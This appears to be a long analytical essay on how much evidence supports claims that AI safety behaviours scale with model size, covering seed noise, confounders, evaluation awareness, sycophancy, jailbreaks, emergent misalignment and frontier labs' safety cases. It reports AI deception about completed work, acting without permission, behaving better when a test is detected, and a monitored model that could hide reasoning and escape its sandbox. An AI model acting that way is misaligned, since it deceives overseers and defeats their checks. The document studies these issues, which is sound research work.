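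The assumption of a shared curve is doubtful for safety, because equally capable models can refuse harmful requests at very different rates. When Ren and colleagues gave models direct harmful requests, more capable base models resisted less often (a rank correlation of −0.51), while chat models showed almost no trend (0.08). If the models were independent, these correlations would differ by about two standard errors. This is modest evidence against putting base and chat models on one trend line.

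### Release date, data and post-training

Larger models are often also newer, with training data closer to the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this problem in 2024 and called it training on the test task. To compare the models fairly, they fine-tuned every model in their sample on the same task-relevant data before testing it. They concluded that training on the test task explained an important part of the newer models' apparent advantage.

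As König and colleagues point out, the correction measures how well a model does after extra training, which may differ from how well the released model does. This difference is serious for safety. If a researcher trained every model to refuse harmful requests before testing it, the results would show how easily models of different sizes learn to refuse, but users would still be talking to the released models, which lack that training.

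Another check is to fit the trend to older models and test it on newer ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for six benchmarks, dividing thousands of models into four periods by date. It estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining computation. For most tasks this upper boundary held in the next period, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding it. A safety claim usually depends on the models that behave worst, and a stable upper boundary is little evidence of how those models behave.

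In the same study, the scores of individual models were irregular. When base models were ordered by computation, the model with more computation scored lower in 27% to 36% of adjacent pairs, depending on the benchmark.

Even models from one company can differ in more than size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users against the evidence) rises roughly with the logarithm of size in five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. But these models also come from three generations of post-training.

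| Size | Qwen generation | Measured resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.5 | 2.59 |
| 4B | 3.5 | 6.42 |
| 4B | 3 | 13.09 |
| 7B | 2.5 | 13.72 |
| 14B | 2.5 | 19.34 |

The larger models all belong to the older generations, so the table fits the claim that newer post-training weakened resistance about as well as the claim that larger models resist more. The two 4B models differ by 6.67, which is more than the difference between the 7B and 14B models. In both generations that have two sizes, the larger model resists more, but two pairs would both show this by chance a quarter of the time.

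### What pooling families can hide

Suppose one family has models of 1B, 3B and 9B that misbehave on 30%, 28% and 26% of test questions. Another has models of 9B, 27B and 81B with rates of 46%, 44% and 42%. In both families, tripling the size lowers the rate by 2 points. A single line fitted to all six models rises by 4 points per tripling, because the family with the larger models has higher rates.

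Giving each family its own starting level recovers the fall of 2 points, but it does not help if the families have different slopes, because a common slope is then an average that may describe none of them. Estimating a slope for each family solves this, but leaves only three models to estimate each one. König and colleagues describe this as a basic tension in the approach, because pooling families makes an estimate more precise but less likely to hold for any particular recipe.

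### How often chance produces a trend

With only a few sizes, a perfectly ordered result is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks. Suppose that no two models tie and their scores differ only through independent noise of the same kind at every size. Then $k$ models can fall in $k!$ equally likely orders, and only one of them rises at every step. A predicted rise therefore appears by chance with probability 1/6 for three sizes, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. If the researcher would also have reported a steady fall as a trend, these probabilities double.

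Testing many behaviours makes a chance trend much more likely. With four model sizes and 20 independent behaviours that size doesn't affect, there is a 57% chance that at least one behaviour rises with every increase in size. There is an 82% chance that at least one either rises with every increase or falls with every increase.

Even with a real effect, the models may not come out in the predicted order. If each step in size raises the true rate by one standard deviation of the noise, three models come out in order only about 54% of the time. That order is about three times as likely with this effect as with none, so observing it is useful but weak evidence.

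These calculations treat each model as an independent draw, but released models are often related. Developers commonly make small models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The small model can then inherit the larger model's quirks, including those caused by the larger model's random seed. In an extreme case, each model's deviation from the true trend equals that of the next larger model plus a new random step. Models of neighbouring sizes then have similar deviations, which makes smooth sequences more common.

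| Number of sizes | Chance of a predicted rise, independent models | Chance of a predicted rise, each copied from its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1/16 |

Shared training data and shared base models cause a related problem. If $n$ models come in groups of $m$, and the deviations within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the models carry about as much information on the overall average as

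$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Fifteen models in three groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as five. A comparison within one group suffers less, because whatever its members share cancels out. The loss is greatest when each group covers a different part of the size range, since the trend then depends on differences between groups. Ren and colleagues included a varied set of models for this reason, warning that models derived from one original, such as Llama 2, could skew their results.

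### Inverse scaling

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues described 11 such tasks in 2023. According to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), some of them involved negation or counterintuitive truths. The organisers tested several model families, with up to 280B parameters, so the result did not depend on one company's training methods.

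Wei and colleagues then tested the tasks on Google's PaLM family, whose largest model had 540B parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell with size and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout. They suggested that the six tasks each contain an easier, distracting task. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and the largest can ignore it.

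More replicates of the smaller models would only have made the downward trend look more certain, because the reversal came beyond the measured range. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that such reversals make scaling trends less reliable for predicting the behavior of larger models than people had thought.

The evidence for the reversal is also limited, because the 540B model was a single run. If that run happened to be unusually good at ignoring distractions, scores on all six tasks could have risen together, so the tasks are not six independent confirmations. The run is still enough to show that the earlier trends need not continue, since one clear exception refutes the claim that every larger model will do worse. A claim about the average larger model would need more runs.

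Trends can change direction at smaller sizes too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback lowered test scores for models below about 10B parameters but raised them for models of 13B and 52B. A series of models that stopped at 10B would have suggested that safety training always makes models somewhat less capable.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) claims that this ability, called evaluation awareness, follows a power law in model size. The paper reports 15 models from four families, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, but it names only ten models outside the excluded Qwen family.

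They looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. At every layer, they averaged the activity over each kind of prompt in 203 pairs and took the difference between the averages. They then scored 400 new prompts by their position along that direction and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation. Each model's result was its AUROC's distance from 0.5 at its best layer, which generally grew with model size.

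The evidence for a power law is weak. Among the named models, only Google's Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and every point above 27B is a single Llama model. The study does not estimate the noise between training runs. Choosing the best layer also slightly favours larger models, because they have more layers. If the activity contained no signal and the layers were independent, the best of 20 layers would typically be about 0.06 from chance and the best of 80 about 0.08. Real layers resemble one another, so the bias is probably smaller. A power law also cannot hold indefinitely, because the distance from chance cannot exceed 0.5.

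The largest problem is that Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen, a family that contradicts the trend, which makes the trend look more general than it is. They removed the Qwen models because the results looked anomalous and other work had suggested that benchmark data had leaked into the models' training. They published the Qwen results in an appendix, where awareness did not rise with size.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of measurement on the same 400 prompts, but added Qwen and tested more sizes per family. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised these prompts, though they may have seen other text about AI testing. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

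| Family | Sizes | AUROC, smallest model to largest | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

None of the three families shows a steady rise, so a universal power law is hard to defend. Manek also describes the Qwen trend as non-monotonic, but that claim is less secure because this study, too, has one run per size. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026 from item sampling alone. The six Qwen values have a standard deviation of 0.042, and seed noise of roughly 0.03 would account for the remaining variation even if size had no effect.

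The fall in Gemma 2 is larger. A gap of 0.17 between two models would be unremarkable only if the combined noise were about 0.06 per model. But Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation and the 27B model in the ordinary way, according to its 2024 report on Gemma 2. The step from 9B to 27B therefore changes the training method as well as the size. Manek tested no model above 32B, so how frontier models behave on this measure remains an open question.

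### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and emergent misalignment

Published trends in sycophancy vary with the test and the range of model sizes. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.963 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size in small models that judge images. The p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of six models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.69 to −0.996, so the strength of the relationship remains uncertain.

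*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. The trends were strongest between 1B and 10B and then levelled off, so a line fitted to the smaller models would predict improvements that the larger ones did not show. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. A 70B model was the least sensitive, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely, which suggests that training matters as well as size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states that the effect of scale on sycophancy depends on the setting.

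Results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, are similarly mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* collects several studies. One found that attacks using many sample dialogues need fewer of them to succeed against larger models. Another found no correlation with size within model families between 7B and 70B parameters. A third found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while other models showed no trend. The studies cover different attacks and different training, so their results do not contradict one another, but they rule out a simple claim that size makes models easier or harder to jailbreak.

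*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The examples in this study were insecure code. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the severity of the effect was 0.67. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.19 to 0.89.

This result depends mainly on the few models above 200B. Two of them, the DeepSeek-V3.1 models, are the base and post-trained versions of one 671B model, so they share a pretraining run, yet the effect was 1.82 in one and 3.74 in the other. GPT-4o is also in this group, but OpenAI has never published its size, so its position on the horizontal axis is an estimate. Size is also ambiguous for DeepSeek's model, which uses only about 37B of its 671B weights for each token.

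An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues found no significant trend between 1B and 32B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* treats this as compatible with a threshold, since its smallest models showed almost no effect. It also cites Chua and colleagues, who found that a 32B Qwen model misbehaved about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with at most 9% for an 8B model from the same family. A threshold is plausible, but distinguishing it from differences between a handful of models would require repeated fine-tuning of several models of known size on both sides.

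### Loss curves from frontier runs

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of successive frontier models, figures outsiders had rarely seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows that loss on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki proposed that companies use such losses to help set shared limits on development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit.

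The table shows losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts. The companies measure loss on different data, so only loss differences within one company are meaningful.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
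|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, because the gains came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was less capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability, but a model can be far more capable than its loss suggests.

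Kaplan also warns that a company under a limit on pretraining loss could make its loss look worse without giving up much. For example, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining might raise the measured loss without harming the model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the company would have no commercial reason to avoid this.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not capture reasoning gains or correspond to any particular task. He adds that nobody knows the floor of the loss, which affects how to read the curve. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.732 for an unreleased model. That drop would remove 18% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 6% if it were 0.3. thezvi questions the measurement itself, suggesting that it may not correct for a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,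 and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out test set is small.

The most important limitation for a scaling claim is that both companies plot loss against time. Architecture, data and computation all changed from model to model, so the curves cannot show what a larger model would achieve under a fixed recipe. Each point also comes from a single run. The losses for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 0.002, and nobody outside the company can tell whether repeating either run would change its loss by that much.

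Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. As preliminary evidence, he gives misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same batch of post-training. Lower scores are better, and they fell from the smallest and weakest base model to the strongest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

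Using the same batch of post-training removes one of the main confounders in comparisons of released models. But noise alone would put four independent models in the predicted order 1 time in 24, and more often if some of the models learned from others. Kaplan also notes that Fable 5.2 scored highest on evaluation awareness. Its misalignment score may be low partly because it detected the audit.

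## Disagreement over how much evidence is enough

Each substitute for repeating a frontier run has a known weakness. Researchers disagree about which weaknesses matter most and how much other evidence can make up for them, partly because they use the evidence for different decisions.

### Where each strategy is weakest

König and colleagues compare research strategies by asking which of their four kinds of validity each one puts at risk.

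| Strategy | Validity most at risk | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Small models in place of the target | External | The effect changes with scale or recipe |
| A cheaper treatment or outcome | Construct | The experiment answers a different question |
| Comparing released models | Internal, and also statistical and external | Something else drives the trend, there are few models, or families differ |
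| Treated and untreated documents in one run | Internal, and also external | Documents affect one another, or the average does not hold for a particular document |
| One run compared with a calculated control | Internal, and others depending on the method | Planted texts affect one another, or the calculation rests on false assumptions |

Every strategy faces threats to validity because it saves computation by replacing part of the ideal experiment, and the replacement relies on an assumption. Often the replaced part would have tested that assumption. For example, researchers cannot use a table of released models to identify a cause that nobody recorded.

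The comparison covers only the threats that a strategy adds. König and colleagues do not consider whether the original test measures what it should, so a flaw in a refusal test would affect every row equally.

They advise researchers to match their claims to these threats and, where feasible, to pursue several strategies in parallel. But when a single study combines strategies, the threats add up. If a study needs three independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true, there is only a 51% chance that all three are. If three separate studies each need one such assumption, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound, although a reader would not know which.

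### When methods agree and are all wrong

Parallel studies help much less if they share an assumption. Suppose every method detects a trend that exists. When there is no trend, a shared assumption fails with probability $s$ and makes every method report one. Otherwise, each method independently reports a false trend with probability $f$. If $k$ methods all report a trend, that result is

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)f^k}$$

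times as likely when the trend is real as when it is not. With $s$ and $f$ both 0.1, one method gives a factor of 5.3, two give 9.2, and no number of methods can give more than 10. Two fully independent methods with the same individual error rate would give 28, and three would give 146. One of the works that König and colleagues cite for their advice is a 2019 paper by Claveau and Grenier on the "surprising failures" of the idea that varied evidence is stronger.

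In privacy research, for example, many studies fine-tune a model on the same texts several times and then measure how much of them it leaks. The question is usually about leakage from pretraining, where a model trains on most texts only once. König and colleagues point to evidence that repetition increases leakage and that models quickly forget texts from early in pretraining. A dozen fine-tuning studies could therefore agree and all overestimate the risk from pretraining.

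Lourie and colleagues describe a more expensive case. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data, so developers trained early large language models on too little text. Hoffmann and co-authors found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each size. Repeating the 2020 experiments with new seeds would have left those choices unchanged and probably confirmed the wrong advice.

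Different methods of studying safety trends often share the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in use. Researchers may give the same test to small replicates, neighbouring checkpoints and released models. If larger models are better at recognising the test, all three methods could show misbehaviour falling with size even if it does not fall in use. Combining methods with different weaknesses is better. Replicated 1B models can show that an effect exceeds seed noise, a forecast published before the target run can test whether the effect continues at the larger size, and data from real conversations can help check whether the test reflects behaviour in use.

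### Replicates, large effects and bold forecasts

Sellam and colleagues distinguished a trained model from the procedure that produced it. The case for requiring replicates follows from this distinction, because measurements from a single run cannot show how far its results are from the procedure's average.

Repeating a frontier run just once would be more useful than such a small sample suggests. Two runs give a very imprecise estimate of seed noise, since the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. But if the two runs differed by 10 points on a refusal test, the claim that seed noise was 1 point would be untenable.

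The usual objection to requiring repeated runs is that developers can afford them only at smaller sizes, where the claim is less interesting and the results may not hold at frontier scale. A strict requirement would also leave every claim about a frontier training recipe unproven, including both a developer's claim that the recipe is safe and an outsider's warning that it is not.

Another position is that a rough noise estimate is enough when the effect is many times larger than the noise. Allen-Zhu applies a similar rule to benchmarks, accepting only differences larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose a behaviour rises by 28 points between two single runs, and the scores vary by 1 point across checkpoints. Seed noise would have to be 10 points, ten times the checkpoint noise, for chance to be a plausible explanation under the usual 5% test. The exact ratio between the two kinds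 of noise therefore matters little.

This reasoning fails if runs fall into two groups, because seed noise can then be many times larger than checkpoint noise. A large effect also does not rule out confounding, such as from different safety training in the larger model.

Supporters of preregistered forecasts can argue that one bold forecast that succeeds is stronger evidence than many repeats at small sizes. Suppose a run has a 90% chance of landing within 1% of its forecast if the trend continues, but only a 20% chance if the trend breaks. A success is then 4.5 times as likely if the trend continues. More small replicates would make the fitted curve more precise, but their results would be the same whether or not the trend broke at larger sizes.

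Marin publishes a predicted loss before its large runs, which fits this position, although the team need not believe that forecasts outweigh replicates. The argument depends heavily on the 20% figure. If the loss would still land within 1% of the forecast 60% of the time when the trend had broken, a successful forecast would favour the trend by a factor of only 1.5. A successful loss forecast is also weak evidence about refusals.

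### Understanding from small models

Lourie and colleagues (2026) argue that small models are better for learning how a design behaves as it grows than for extrapolating exact numbers. They fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs of models with 4M to 34M weights. The laws agreed near the measured sizes but gave very different estimates of the loss floor, which dominates any forecast for much larger models.

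They tried their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether to put a transformer's normalization layers before or after each block of computation. A transformer is the standard language-model architecture, and these layers keep its internal values on a steady scale. The team tested both designs at 4M, 34M and 134M weights, with 128 or more hyperparameter configurations at each size. By the team's own compute ratios, this took about as much computation as five runs of a 1B model.

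Normalizing after each block made the models harder to tune, and normalizing before it gave better scaling over the sizes tested. The extrapolated curves were less helpful because the long-range result depended on a fitting choice. Normalizing after seemed to win eventually if the two designs could have different loss floors, but normalizing before stayed ahead if they shared one. The tuning difficulty, however, was observed directly. The team recommended normalizing before each block, which is also the field's choice.

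This test was easier than one on a new question would be, because everyone already knew the right answer. The approach also works only while the data stay fixed, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, and safety behaviour depends heavily on data. If a company requires a model to refuse 99% of some kind of request, a qualitative understanding of the trend does not show whether the next model will meet that requirement.

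Because results for 1.3B models vary widely between seeds, Allen-Zhu replaces ordinary text with synthetic tasks that each isolate one skill. Models of that size trained on ordinary text also fail at very simple two-step reasoning. If they are told the birth years of three people, and which of those three was born in the same year as each of three other people, they can only guess what year the other three were born.

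A synthetic task avoids both problems, because a researcher can generate unlimited examples at a suitable difficulty. In one of the five tasks, a model must evaluate an expression such as $(a \times b) + (c - d)$ modulo 23 without writing out steps. Even small models can learn such tasks, and differences between architectures become clear. Allen-Zhu compares this approach to physicists studying motion on frictionless planes, and reports that preliminary results from models with 1B to 8B parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens, closely match the findings from the synthetic tasks.

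But the tasks are stable partly because Allen-Zhu chose stable ones. One selection criterion excludes tests of whether a skill extends to inputs longer than those in training, because the results depend on the seed and the order of training. This is sensible for comparing architectures, but it leaves out a kind of behaviour for which seeds matter most. Zhao and colleagues found their two groups of runs on such a task, adding longer numbers. A tendency to refuse or deceive may also depend on many skills at once, so an experiment that isolates one skill could miss the tendency.

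### Testing the model in hand

A developer deciding whether to release a finished model may not need a scaling claim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies. Nine define levels of dangerous capability, and most compare the model's own test results with these levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

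OpenAI acted on tests of this kind in 2026 when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with a task without permission. Users would have received this particular model, so it didn't matter to them whether another seed would have produced a better one.

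OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, and to judge whether a new run is likely to avoid the problem, it has to consider the recipe. Forecasts also matter before a run starts, when there is no finished model to test. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical level.

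### Why the standard may depend on the decision

Evidence that is too weak for a scientific conclusion can still be strong enough to justify a precaution. Suppose a developer is considering a larger training run and suspects that an unwanted behaviour increases with model size. Adding safeguards first would delay the run. The costs in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Decision | If the behaviour rises with size | If it does not |
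|---|---|---|
| Delay and add safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Start now | 200 | 0 |

A delay costs 10 million, which is wasted if the alarm was false. False reassurance costs 200 million, or 190 million more than the delay would have. If the behaviour rises with probability $p$, starting now has an expected cost of $200p$ million, so delay is cheaper whenever $p$ is above 5%.

Suppose the developer initially puts the probability at 3%. The expected cost of starting the run is then 6 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so the developer would start. It then sees the comparison from the earlier error budget, in which the behaviour rose from 24% to 31%, with seed noise of 3 points in each run. The difference was only 1.5 standard errors, which fails the usual test, but the result is about $e^{1.5^2/2} \approx 3.1$ times as likely if the true rise is 7 points as if there is none. This raises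 the probability to 8.7% and the expected cost of starting to 17 million, so delay is now cheaper.

Starting the run requires much stronger evidence, because this developer must be at least 95% confident that the behaviour does not increase with model size. Even if the two models had scored exactly the same, with similar noise the 95% interval for the true difference would be about ±9 points. Finding no significant increase is therefore far from showing that there is none.

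One objection to this standard is that most of its warnings would be wrong. At a probability of 8.7%, about 91 out of 100 would be false alarms, and people who had heard dozens of them might ignore a true one. In the example, if each false alarm also did more than about $8 million of damage to the developer's credibility, delay would no longer be cheaper. This objection applies more to public warnings than to quiet precautions. A developer can also protect its credibility by stating how uncertain a warning is, provided the audience remembers the uncertainty.

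The answer also depends on the estimate of harm, which is usually the least certain number. If the harm were 100 million instead of 200 million, delay would be worthwhile only above a 10% probability, and the same evidence would favour starting. People who agree about the seed noise can therefore still disagree about whether to delay.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In August 2026, OpenAI issued a warning based on a low standard of evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it gathered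 more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training.

This plan assumes that the behaviour carries over to the larger scale. The announcement does not state how many smaller runs OpenAI would need or what results would be good enough.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If so, a company cannot simply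 reuse the safety case for its last model.

The guidelines rely heavily on controlling runs in progress. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and for limits on how often models recognise that they are being tested. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's August post describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

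If the monitoring works, OpenAI does not need to know how a second run would have turned out, because it can stop the current one. But this assumes the monitoring will keep working as models become more capable, which is also a scaling claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be reliable. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. A model that could hide its reasoning and escape its restricted environment would defeat two layers at once.

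### Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and either observed or expected acceleration can meet it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. This kind of threshold can trigger precautions before there are enough models to establish a trend, but outsiders cannot check an expectation by repeating a test.

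The company's public wording had been more reassuring a few months earlier, when its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which described an overall factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but the uncertainty is so large that it matters little whether the estimate falls just above or just below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

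METR also made its own estimate, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

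That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is outside the interval. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Repeating a training run would distinguish between these explanations only if the earlier scores had been low by chance.

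The conclusion also depends on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust both METR's description of the evidence and its interpretation.

### What outsiders would need to see

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out that third parties cannot verify the losses OpenAI measured on its own code either.

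Much of the evidence needed to judge a scaling claim would reveal little about how to train a better model. Outsiders would need to know how many runs the developer started, how many it abandoned, and how much each test score varied between seeds at the largest model size it trained more than once. They would also need the original forecast with its interval, the changes the developer made to the recipe during the run, and the results of every safety test it tried.

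The number of attempts matters because companies can choose which results to publish. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories evaluate many variants privately and release only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above the variants' true level on average. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the selection.

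Developers could provide some of this evidence without revealing the figures behind it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a forecast before the run and show the forecast to an assessor afterwards, which would prove that nobody had changed it. An assessor could also report a difference between two models as a multiple of the seed noise without disclosing either score.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 that give four outside assessors more access, which can include checkpoints, training data and contact with researchers. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining claims about, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and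 Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

With this access, assessors could compare checkpoints and check a developer's account of its smaller runs.
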